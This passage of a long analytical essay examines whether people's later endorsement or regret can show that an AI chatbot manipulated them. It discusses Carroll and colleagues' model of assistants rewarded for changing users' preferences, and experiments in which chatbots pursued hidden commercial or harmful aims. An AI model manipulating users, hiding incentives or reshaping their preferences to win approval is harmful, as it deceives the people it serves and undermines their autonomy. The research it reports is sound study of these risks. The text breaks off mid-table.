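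The objection is partly useful to a researcher questioning the saver. If she endorses the risky plan after the debriefing, the researcher can present the strongest honest case for the steady plan and ask again. If she then withdraws her endorsement, it mostly reflected the framing. An endorsement she maintains is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out Sunstein's possibility that the chatbot permanently changed her taste.

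### Adaptive preferences, later consent and transformative experience

Philosophers discussed versions of this problem before the debate about nudges. Besides quoting Orwell, Sunstein cites the political theorist Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the standard treatment of adaptive preferences, meaning wants that people adjust to fit what they can get. The title comes from the fable in which a fox, unable to reach some grapes, decides that they are sour. If welfare consisted of satisfied wants, getting the fox to stop wanting the grapes would improve his life as much as lowering the branch, and Elster thought this a serious defect in theories that define welfare this way. Mary's position differs somewhat from the fox's because she can switch to Gold whenever she likes, but her contentment adapts to her circumstances much as his does.

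Elster separated adaptation from learning by asking what happens when the circumstances change back. Suppose a woman moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer city life. If she returns to the country, her preference should reverse if she had only grown used to her surroundings, but persist if she had learned what both are like. By this test Mary has adapted, since she comes to favor each plan in turn, and Jonathan has probably learned. The test is close to the one that Sugden's example suggests for Thomas. It can detect approval that merely tracks the situation, but passing it doesn't prove that the approval came from learning, because a thoroughly indoctrinated person's preferences wouldn't reverse either.

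People have also tried to use later approval to justify interference, not only to measure its effects. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to recognise their wisdom, so the child's later approval counts rather than the child's present attitude. Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) extended the idea to adults. It argues that the justification for coercing someone for their own good rests on that person's actual consent, given before or afterwards. A readiness to consent if asked or given further information can also count, which anticipates the idea of informed endorsement.

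Mary's case exposes a weakness in later consent. A strict parent and an indulgent one can both raise adults who approve of how they grew up, so both win the wager. Without some limit, the defence would also license brainwashing, which succeeds only when the victim ends up approving. Carter called the condition she proposed "rather complex", and critics still attacked it heavily. Consent given beforehand avoids this difficulty because the interference can't have produced it, but the saver never gave such consent.

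C. L. Ten, a philosopher who wrote on Mill, gives later judgement a smaller role. In *Weak Paternalism*, reproduced on the Victorian Web, he defends interfering with people whose decisions are substantially impaired, such as someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. Such people are likely to be grateful later, but the justification doesn't depend on it. If they condemn the interference, any further interference is wrong, but the original act remains justified as long as nobody knew at the time that they would object. Sunstein's filter also treats disapproval as a constraint, and neither he nor Ten gives approval much weight. Ten's defence doesn't cover the savings chatbot anyway, because it interfered for the company's good.

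The third case doesn't require anyone to have interfered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, following the philosopher L. A. Paul, calls an experience transformative if it radically changes someone both epistemically and personally. The person learns what the experience is like, which she could not have known without having it, and her core preferences or life goals change. The entry's example is falling in love for the first time. Someone deciding whether to seek such an experience can't consult the preferences she will have afterward, and it isn't obvious that she should defer to them if she could.

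Sunstein and Paul (2024) conclude in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* that the "as judged by themselves" standard is indeterminate for certain life-changing decisions. In their 2025 version, they explain that people might be happy with their choices either way. They think welfare criteria may resolve the indeterminacy, despite serious questions about incommensurability (whether such different lives can be weighed on a common scale).

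Having children is a transformative experience, and a woman who would be equally glad of a life with or without them has not been manipulated in either life. If a person would approve of the outcome under either of two influences, her approval can't be used to choose between the outcomes, but it doesn't show that anyone did something wrong.

### Education and indoctrination

Education can also produce the approval by which it is judged. A student with no interest in music theory may take a course, come to care about the subject, and be glad she took it. The same can happen to a recruit who had no interest in a sect before spending a year in it. Either might well also have been glad if they had spent the year quite differently. Yet most people would count the student's gratitude in favour of the course and dismiss the recruit's.

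One difference may be in what the two have learned. The student now judges with knowledge she used to lack, and other people can check that knowledge. Jonathan's warnings resemble education for this reason. But education does more than give people accurate information. A good music course also changes tastes, which nobody can check against the facts. Accuracy also isn't sufficient, because a chatbot could push the saver towards the risky plan using only carefully selected true statements.

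The two influences also treat opposing views differently. A decent teacher leaves the student able to hear criticism of the subject and to give up studying it. The sect restricts what its recruits hear, or teaches them in advance why critics aren't worth listening to. Such preparation can make an approval look robust, so holding firm against the opposite framing is an imperfect test. It matters more whether the recruit could weigh the criticism, and we can find that out only by examining how the sect trained him.

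A preference can count even if someone else put it there. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, considers this for recommender systems, the software that picks what people see next on a platform. He bases authenticity on volitional alignment and self-understanding. Recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires, their desires about what to want, because they rely on uninformative signals from behaviour. But they can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are. Brown also argues that if past decisions are part of who someone is, then the recommendations that influenced those decisions helped make her that person. On this view, the saver's new taste for risk could be authentically hers even though a chatbot produced it. That would depend on whether she wants to have the taste, which is a different question from whether she likes the plan.

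A researcher can't tell from the ranking a user ends up with whether the chatbot educated or indoctrinated her. The researcher would also need to know what the chatbot told her, what it kept from her, and whether she could have pushed back.

### Scoring an AI system by the preferences it changed

The problem is more acute with AI systems because developers can train them on people's approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. It soothes her, and she eats fast food without guilt and ends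 up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. To this they add a set of cognitive states, written θ. A cognitive state includes anything in a person that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

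Their simplest example has two cognitive states. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates the two actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer. Influenced Bob always wants to see it. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. Its total score depends on which Bob does the rating:

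| Whose ratings count | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

When the system is scored by later approval (the last row), influence gives a higher score even if the system acts only once, 100 compared with 10. Under moment-by-moment scoring, natural Bob's displeasure counts against the system first, so influence gives a higher score only from the third step on.

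Bob's case has the same structure as Mary's, with each version of him approving of his own outcome. Sunstein's standard would leave the choice between the two Bobs open, but a system in training gets more reward from whichever Bob approves more strongly. If natural Bob rated being left alone at 100 and influenced Bob rated the conspiracy theories at only 10, the same scoring rule would favour leaving him alone. Training on later approval therefore favours whichever version of a person is easiest to please. Asking people for only a yes or no wouldn't remove the incentive to influence them, so long as influenced people say yes more often.

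The numbers are meaningful only if the enthusiasm of two different selves can be compared, which many philosophers and economists dispute. Carroll and colleagues try to stay neutral on whether it can. They also point out that natural Bob can't settle the outcome by reporting a stronger dislike, because influenced Bob could exaggerate in response.

They see something close to final scoring in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers. People compare the answers after reading them, so the training can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or withheld information if these win the reader over. The correspondence depends on simplifying assumptions, and Bob's case shows that the incentive can exist but doesn't measure how strong it is in real chatbots.

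A researcher who asks the saver about her regret in a single experiment creates no such incentive, because nobody trained the chatbot on her answer. The incentive would appear if the company began selecting chatbots for low regret after debriefing. Those chatbots could lower regret by giving better advice, or by changing customers' tastes so thoroughly that the debriefing no longer bothered them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the second route "preference laundering", in which the system's objectives become encoded in what the user wants over a long interaction.

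Other ways of choosing whose ratings count also have problems. If the initial self always decides, people get stuck with the views they had when training began. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learned its user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, and so keeps encouraging them. Letting the initial self decide doesn't prevent influence either. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy, and once he becomes one he hates it. An assistant that helps him become a poet turns him into someone who rejects the result. His case is the reverse of Mary's, because each of his selves prefers the life he doesn't have.

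Their own proposal is more cautious. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

EU(policy; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ) for every θ,

where EU is the expected total reward according to that self. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one on which no other passing policy improves for one self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this criterion ParetoUD. It protects Bob, because natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories. But it can forbid nearly everything, as they admit, since any reachable self has a veto.

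It would also veto a nudge from an AI personal trainer to Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. The nudge would get her to work out, which would leave her energised. Tired Diana rates the nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energised Diana rates them at 100 and −100. Bob's ratings are the same, yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would like it to get Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues mark the nudge to Diana as hard to assess, because it might also be paternalistic. They argue that no formula using only the ratings could treat Bob and Diana differently.

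One could reply that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues concede that the result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information in practice. They also accept that their reward functions can't directly express what a person thinks about being influenced. Bob rates what the system shows him, but he can't rate how it changes him. Researchers could record some of what the model omits by asking the saver separately about the plan and about how the chatbot changed her mind.

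### Limits in place of scores

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD is nearly trivial, because doing nothing always passes it and so in real settings it would often recommend doing nothing. This is slightly unfair. Doing nothing always meets the veto condition, but ParetoUD rejects it when another passing policy is better for some self and worse for none. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to, and the system can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD recommends this influence. The practical objection still holds, though, because real people have many possible selves and few influences will please them all.

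Kanwal and Tran think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they propose governing it with several limits at once. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, requires the person's dissatisfaction at a chosen end point to stay below a threshold. The system measures this dissatisfaction by how much she would rather have had some readily available alternative, judged by the preferences she has at that point. This limit alone would allow the conspiracy theories, since Bob has no complaints once he has been influenced. They therefore add a cap on how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. They also require that the system not increase, in expectation, factual error in the beliefs on which the person's preferences depend.

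These limits would cover Bob's case if the conspiracy theories are false, and they would also cover a chatbot that left the saver believing the advice was impartial. But a chatbot might stay within all three if it disclosed the commission, talked her into taking more risk with accurate but one-sided arguments, and shifted her tastes only a little.

Using endorsement as a threshold also weakens the incentive in Bob's example, because a system gains nothing under this rule by making people more enthusiastic than the threshold requires. Some incentive remains because Kanwal and Tran still have the system maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, which includes how well the system satisfies her preferences, and those may have changed by then.

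Their framework is a sketch that leaves the thresholds, the distance measure and the baseline for others to specify. Much depends on the baseline. For education, they suggest that it might be what a human tutor would have done, which builds in a judgement about which influence is legitimate. They add that a baseline of no intervention can mislead when someone's path already includes serious harm, such as addiction.

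A recent experiment suggests that AI influence doesn't always produce approval. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked options and could revise their rankings after talking to an AI system that used established persuasive techniques such as anchoring. Even without personalisation, 26.7 per cent reconsidered their rankings. When the system tailored conversations to participants' context, they reported feeling more influenced than others did, but they were not significantly more confident, did not endorse the recommendation more strongly, and did not rate the system any better or worse. The researchers note that a lower rating could have been a sign that participants recognised the influence and objected to it. Approval stayed flat while influence grew, so a researcher who relies on approval would learn as little here as in Mary's case, even though the system didn't have to manufacture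 anyone's approval.

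## Endorsement after debriefing

When the saver says after a debriefing that she endorses the change, she may be thinking of her new plan, her new appetite for risk, how the chatbot treated her, or whether she would take its advice again. A researcher who asks one general question can't tell which she means.

### Four things a person can endorse

The outcome is the situation that the influence brought about. The saver's money is in the risky plan, and she can ask whether she would still choose that plan knowing what she knows now. The change in herself is whatever is now different about her beliefs or wants. If the chatbot made her keener on risk, that may affect her mortgage or her choice of job as well as her savings, and she can ask whether she is glad of the change. The means are what the chatbot did to influence her, such as hiding the commission and dwelling on missed opportunities.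 She can also endorse or reject being influenced that way again in future decisions.

Now take a smoker who asks a health chatbot about his cough. The chatbot says that the cough is an early sign of lung disease. This is false, and the company running the chatbot has instructed it to tell every smoker the same. He quits, and learns the truth a year later. He and the saver might answer as follows:

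| | The saver | The smoker |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Would still choose the risky plan | Is delighted to have quit |
| The change in the person | Dislikes having become someone who checks prices every hour | Is glad that cigarettes no longer tempt him |
| The means | Shrugs, since most salespeople earn a commission | Is furious about the lie |
| Being influenced that way again | Refuses, because the next commission might be on a plan that doesn't suit her | Refuses |

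If the smoker could give only one answer, recording an endorsement would hide the lie, and recording regret would suggest that quitting had harmed him. Ted, the smoker in Sunstein's examples, quit after seeing graphic pictures on the packets, and he could be content on all four counts because nobody lied to him. The saver's answers show that someone can tolerate a method once without accepting it as a practice. She was lucky that the commission was on a plan she likes.

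The answers can also affect one another. Some people don't want to keep anything they got through a trick, so the saver might give up a plan that suits her for that reason alone. A researcher who saw only that she gave it up would wrongly conclude that the plan was bad for her. Asking whether she would want the same plan if an impartial adviser had suggested it would help separate her opinion of the plan from her objection to the trick.

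Her judgement of the outcome bears on what Akbulut and colleagues call outcome harm, and her judgement of the means bears on process harm. Their public policy studies show why a researcher can't substitute one for the other. They told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false promises, and gave another version only a covert goal. An AI judge found such cues in 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's, yet the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two versions changed participants' beliefs or got them to act. Two people could therefore reach the same opinion about, say, police use of facial recognition after quite different treatment, and a researcher who asked only whether they stood by it might well get the same answer from both.

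### Satisfaction and consent

Endorsement differs from satisfaction, which is being pleased with the advice or the adviser. People can be satisfied without knowing that anyone was steering them. In the emotional scenarios that Sabour and colleagues ran, 86.4 per cent of participants found the manipulative agent helpful and 87.1 per cent found the neutral one helpful, so a satisfaction survey would hardly have distinguished the two. But participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases after talking to the manipulative agent, against 12.8 per cent after talking to the neutral one.

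People can also be satisfied with an agent they suspect of having a hidden motive. One agent in the financial scenarios had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological strategies. Of the participants who talked to it, 78.9 per cent found it helpful, and 28.9 per cent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about motives. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some participants must have done both. People can also endorse an influence that did not satisfy them at the time. A patient may find a doctor's lecture on exercise tiresome and be grateful for it a year later.

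Prior consent is permission given before the influence takes place, and it can make an otherwise wrong influence acceptable. Endorsement is a judgment about an influence that has already happened. A woman who asks a chatbot to talk her out of a bad habit has consented, but she may still regret how it went. The smoker endorses having quit, though he never consented to being frightened.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with hidden incentives in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, and treated the study as involving authorised deception. Participants agreed to the procedures beforehand but learned of the incentive only at the end. Nobody can consent to a particular hidden incentive without learning what it is, so consenting to the study doesn't show what a participant thinks of the chatbot's influence on her.

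Staying in a conversation isn't consent to persuasion, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cautions against treating ordinary engagement that way. Some participants saw live warnings while they talked to a manipulative chatbot, and 40.5 per cent of their messages contained no pushback, though that count includes the first few messages, before any warning. The study also required at least seven messages, so participants couldn't show their disapproval by ending the chat early.

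Endorsement comes closest to prior consent when a person says she would accept being influenced that way again. If the debriefed saver says she is happy for the chatbot to keep promoting plans that earn its owner a commission, she is giving permission for next time. But the influence she is permitting differs from what happened to her, because she now knows about the commission.

### What a debriefing can disclose

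A debriefing can disclose that the adviser was an AI system, what incentive it had, which tactics it used, and what a neutral system would have advised. Each disclosure can change a person's answer for a different reason.

The saver knew she was talking to a chatbot, so learning that an AI was involved would not surprise her. Someone who thought the adviser was human might have confided more, or assumed that the adviser knew from experience what living on a small pension is like. Learning the truth could make such a person object to how she was influenced without changing her view of the plan, since it gives her little reason to reject an argument she can check for herself.

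The incentive matters because it changes how much the recommendation is worth as evidence. Suppose the saver starts with even odds that the risky plan suits her. Suppose also that an impartial adviser would recommend it 90 per cent of the time if it did suit her and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. On hearing the recommendation from such an adviser, she should raise the probability that it suits her to

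0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82 per cent.

A chatbot working for a commission recommends the plan in either case, so its recommendation should leave her at 50 per cent. When she learns of the commission, she has reason to lower her confidence from 82 to 50 per cent, even if the chatbot said nothing false. Arguments she can check, such as a comparison of past returns, still count as evidence, though she now has reason to wonder which arguments the chatbot left out.

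Some evidence suggests that the incentive matters more than any particular technique. Sabour and colleagues gave their manipulative agent only a hidden objective, and gave a second agent both a hidden objective and psychological strategies. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about as often after talking to the first agent (42.3 per cent of cases) as after talking to the second (41.5 per cent).

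Learning the tactics mostly affects what the saver thinks of the chatbot's methods, but it may also help her see which part of her reasoning to check. If the chatbot claimed that the offer closed that night, she can ask what she would have decided with a week to think. But a list of tactics is a poor guide to what changed her mind. Shen and colleagues applied four published methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to their 1,035 conversations and compared the scores with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the shift, but only weakly (0.137, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

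Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move in the model's direction when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These findings are tentative because they are correlations and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. Still, telling the saver in a debriefing that the chatbot played on her fears might lead her to blame her choice on something that had little to do with it.

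The researcher may not even know which tactics the chatbot used. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.352 to 0.486 on kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. An AI classifier hardly agreed with them (0.010 to 0.106). The researchers therefore made the chatbot choose its tactic before it wrote each reply and took the label from that plan. Outsiders would not normally have access to such a plan for a company's chatbot.

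The commission is a reason for the saver to disregard the chatbot, but she would have a reason to prefer the steady plan if she heard that an impartial system would have recommended it. The live warnings came from DISARM, an interface that also showed users a summary ending with a note on what a healthier version of the assistant would have done. That assistant was imaginary. Sabour and colleagues used a real neutral agent, and the participants who talked to it did not all make the same choice. In the financial scenarios, they switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases and to a harmful one in roughly as many. An honest debriefing would therefore describe how people's choices divided after neutral advice instead of giving the saver a single neutral answer.

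### The debriefing as a framing

One can object that a debriefing merely replaces the chatbot's framing with the researcher's. Sugden's Thomas changed his mind about the operation when he went from his doctor's account of it to a website's. The saver's answer may likewise depend on whether the researcher tells her that the chatbot "manipulated" her or that it "recommended a plan on which its owner earns a commission", even though both descriptions can be true of the same conversation.

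The debriefing in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* illustrates the problem. It told participants that the researchers had deliberately prompted the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, and it named the hidden incentive. Participants then rated again whether the advice had pushed them towards one conclusion. Someone who had just heard this would have found it awkward to say no. Psychologists call this a demand effect, where participants give the answer the study seems to expect. Every participant had talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim, and there was no milder version of the debriefing, so the data can't show how much of the change came from the facts rather than the wording.

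A defender of debriefing can reply that learning a new fact is different from hearing the same facts with a different emphasis. Thomas's two accounts stressed different sides of one operation, whereas the saver learns about a commission that the company had hidden from her and that she would surely have wanted to know about. This is a good reason to disclose the commission, but it doesn't settle which other facts belong in the debriefing or how to word them.

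Skipping the debriefing wouldn't avoid the problem either. Just as Carolyn has to put the cafeteria food in some order, the researcher has to question the saver in some context. Without a debriefing, the saver answers in the context the chatbot created, in which the advice looks impartial.

The researcher can also test how much the wording matters by writing severe and mild debriefings that contain the same facts and assigning savers to them at random. If 60 per cent reject the plan after the severe version and 56 per cent after the mild one, the wording makes little difference. If the figures are 60 and 25, the result depends mostly on the wording. Both versions should also give the honest reasons for choosing the risky plan, or the saver will hear only the case against it.

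Researchers can also give participants a chance to argue back. Before their main experiment, the DISARM team interviewed 12 people who had talked to an early version of the chatbot. The interviewer went through the transcript with each person and asked whether the messages from before the first warning now read differently, and whether any of the labels seemed wrong. Nobody rejected a label outright, and several people said the labels matched what they had already sensed. The labels may have been right, but the participants came from the researchers' own networks and may have been inclined to agree.

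These precautions limit the researcher's influence on the answer but do not remove it. For instance, she still decides to mention the commission in the debriefing and to leave out the chatbot's poor record on house prices.

### What the experiments asked, and when

Of the four experiments, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the most about what people thought once they knew the truth. The researchers recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and analysed 488 responses after filtering. Each person rated eight statements, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and rated their confidence in each answer. The software then offered them two to four topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest. Participants picked the topic they would be most likely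 to raise with a chatbot, then sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. With someone who asked about managing money, for example, the aim might be to encourage high-risk decisions.

Of the participants analysed, 250 had an ordinary chat window and the other 238 had the DISARM interface, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click to see the tactic and the incentive behind it.

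The 250 people in what the researchers call the control condition talked to the same manipulative chatbot as everyone else, so they are not a true control arm. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.30 points for people with live disclosures. Confidence in the new rating rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the disclosures reduced the shift in belief without making people less confident.

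The 15.30-point rise brought the average rating from 37.48 to about 53, close to the point the scale labels "uncertain". Some of that rise might have happened without any persuasion, because the software picked topics on which people had just given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to go up when people rate again. The software picked topics the same way for both groups, so this doesn't affect the 12-point gap between them.

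After the conversation, participants rated the advice on five statements. They then received the partial debriefing, which revealed the chatbot's instructions and its incentive, and rated the same statements again. A full debriefing on the purpose of the study came only at the very end. The averages, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), were:

| The advice | No live disclosures, before reveal | No live disclosures, after reveal | Live disclosures, before reveal | Live disclosures, after reveal |
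|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Was well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Could help | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Both groups thought worse of the advice after the reveal. Participants without live disclosures changed their ratings of accuracy, balance and bias more than the others did, as one would expect, since they were hearing about the manipulation for the first time. But on all five statements, they still thought better of the advice after the reveal than the others had before it. Seeing a tactic labelled in the reply one is reading may be more convincing than hearing a general account at the end. Impressions may also outlast the information that produced them.

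Participants' answers varied widely around these averages. The group without live disclosures averaged 3.63 on planning to act on the advice after the reveal, slightly below the midpoint of 4, but the standard deviation was 1.96, so some people must still have intended to follow advice from a chatbot they now knew had a harmful aim. That could be reasonable, because the statement covers "at least some of this advice" and a chatbot with a bad aim can also offer good tips. It also isn't clearly an endorsement of what happened to them.

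These questions cover the means fairly well, since bias and balance describe how the chatbot treated people. Participants also rated whether the incentive was morally wrong, but the researchers don't report those answers. The ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and intention to act are about the advice, which is close to the outcome.

One item touches on future influence. At the start of the study and again after the partial debriefing, participants said whether they would be comfortable acting on an AI assistant's advice without double-checking it. The average fell from 3.29 to 2.99 without live disclosures and from 3.47 to 3.07 with them. But the item is about AI assistants in general, and participants might be warier of this chatbot than of others.

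The study collected little about how participants viewed their own change in belief once they knew about the incentive. They wrote about whether and why their opinion had changed, but only before the reveal. Afterward, they rated how far the reveal had changed their opinion of the chatbot, its information, or both. A participant who now thought much less of the chatbot but kept her new belief could give the same rating as one who had dropped the belief. The described procedure doesn't include a second rating of the belief after the reveal, so it is unknown how much of the 15.30-point change would have remained.

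Such a rating would have been easy to add. For beliefs, it would directly measure whether people endorse the outcome, because standing by a belief just means still thinking it true. It would not show whether someone is glad to have changed her mind. She might still think that companies generally act in users' best interests but resent that a chatbot with a hidden interest in her data gave her the idea.

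The DISARM team adapted their chatbot and belief statements from Shen and colleagues, who assigned 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to six conditions. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none, and each version worked with or without a profile of the participant. In one topic, very close to the saver's, participants asked whether to start investing, and the researchers measured their agreement that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.

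The researchers decided which incentives were harmful and which were prosocial, drawing on published lists of AI risks. They collected belief ratings before and after the conversation and disclosed the incentive at the end. The DISARM team credit them with the question of whether the incentive was morally wrong, but people answering it judge the chatbot's aim, not the change in themselves.

The prosocial conditions resemble the smoker's case, because a chatbot with a hidden agenda steers people towards something that is supposed to be good for them. Asking those participants separately about the result and the method would show whether people really give the split answers that the smoker gives. Shen and colleagues note that steering someone away from a considered personal choice may benefit society and still be paternalistic towards that person.

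Sabour and colleagues defined harm more rigidly, by specifying which options in each scenario counted as harmful. Their results section reports that participants in the financial scenarios switched to a harmful option 61.4 per cent of the time with the manipulative agent and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one. Their abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent. By either set of figures, people quite often switched to a "harmful" option after talking to the neutral agent, which was trying to help them. The agent may sometimes have advised badly, or some people may have had their own reasons for liking, say, a fitness tracker with a low initial price. Participants could have said which, but the researchers report only ratings and feedback collected before the debriefing.

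Akbulut and colleagues did not mark any option as harmful. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they had the model argue for one side of a choice. In the health studies, for instance, one sleeping tablet worked quickly but left some users groggy the next morning, while the other was slow and gentle. The researchers measured how often people's opinions strengthened or flipped in the model's direction, and compared this with the rate among people who had read slanted cards. Which tablet is better depends largely on the person taking it, so the participants were well placed to judge whether the conversation had changed their minds for the worse. But the only questions in the debriefing tested whether participants had understood it.

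Asking these participants about the outcome would have been hard in any case, because the researchers had invented the tablets and the funds. The debriefing for the finance task disclosed that no investment had taken place. A participant can't endorse her stake in a fund that doesn't exist, although she could still say whether she is glad the conversation made her keener on risk. The experiment on sponsored books avoided this difficulty because its participants made a real choice and could make it again after the debriefing.

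## Regret as a sign of harm

When the saver learns about the commission, she may say she regrets choosing the risky plan. This could be evidence that the chatbot harmed her, but people use "regret" for several different reactions, and some of them have little to do with the chatbot.

### What people regret

Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, define regret as the emotion people feel when they realise or imagine that their present situation would be better had they decided differently. They add that it comes with self-blame and a wish to undo what happened. Regret therefore involves both a comparison with a forgone option and a sense of having chosen wrongly. The saver regrets choosing the risky plan if she thinks the steady one would have served her better and blames herself for passing it up. If the steady plan earned more this year but she still thinks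 the risky one was a sensible choice, she makes the comparison without feeling that she chose wrongly.

A person can be disappointed without having made a mistake. Zeelenberg and Pieters use the psychologist Janet Landman's example of a child who is disappointed that the Tooth Fairy forgot his tooth, while his parents regret forgetting it. On one account, the difference depends on what people compare their situation with. A smoker with lung cancer feels regret when she compares herself with the healthy person she would have been had she never smoked, and disappointment when she thinks of luckier friends who smoked and stayed well. Connolly and Reb (2005), in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, find this account intuitively appealing but report that the only direct test they know of failed to confirm it. The two emotions still seem to go with different behaviour. When Zeelenberg and Pieters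 studied dissatisfied customers, regret predicted switching to another company, and disappointment predicted complaining and telling other people.

People who resent something blame somebody else for it. The smoker whom a chatbot frightened into quitting resents being lied to but doesn't regret quitting. The saver may resent the company and also blame herself for believing its chatbot, though she may blame herself less the more she blames the company.

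Self-blame seems to depend on whether people can justify what they did. *Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) proposes decision justification theory, on which regret combines an unfavourable comparison of outcomes with self-blame for a poor choice. In one of the experiments that Connolly and Reb cite in its support, participants judged how much a football coach would regret losing a match. When his team had been winning before, they expected more regret if he had changed the line-up than if he had kept it. When it had been losing, they expected the reverse, apparently because they thought the earlier defeats justified a change.

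If the saver concludes that anyone would have believed the chatbot, she can justify her choice and has little to blame herself for. On this theory, a skilful deception should cause less regret than a clumsy one that does the same damage. This is only an inference, because the coach experiment involved no deception and asked people to imagine someone else's feelings. But it is a reason to doubt that regret tracks the amount of harm.

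Connolly and Reb also separate regret by its target:

- Outcome regret is about what happened. The saver wishes her money hadn't halved.
- Option regret is about what she chose. She wishes she had picked the steady plan.
- Process regret is about how she decided. She wishes she had checked who ran the chatbot.

The saver can have process regret while still preferring the risky plan. Connolly and Reb cite Sugden's 1985 example of a man who drives home from a party after drinking too much, arrives safely, and later reproaches himself. They wonder how typical he is, because considerable evidence suggests that people look for causes and criticise their choices mainly when things go badly. If the risky plan doubles in value, the saver may never ask how she came to choose it.

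Researchers disagree about whether regret requires self-blame. Zeelenberg and Pieters hold that people feel regret only over outcomes they could have prevented. But Connolly and two colleagues asked people to imagine students whom a computer had moved from an excellent section of a course to a mediocre one. People expected these students to feel considerable regret, though less than students who had chosen to move. So a participant who reports "regret" may only wish that things had gone differently.

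The comparison also depends on what she knows about the option she gave up. *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede suggesting that people may feel less regret when they can observe the option they gave up than when it remains uncertain. If the debriefing leaves out how the steady plan performed, the saver may imagine it doing better than it did.

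### The Decision Regret Scale

A widely used tool for measuring regret comes from medicine. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) found no validated, reliable way to measure regret after health care decisions, so in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* they tested a scale of five statements on four groups of patients making different decisions.

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* sets out the scoring. The researcher subtracts 1 from each rating and multiplies by 25, which gives a number from 0 to 100. She then reverses the numbers for the two unfavourable statements and averages all five. A score of 0 means no regret, and 100 means the most regret the scale can record. The saver might answer as follows after her debriefing:

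| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree (2) | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Disagree (4) | 100 − 75 = 25 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Neutral (3) | 50 |
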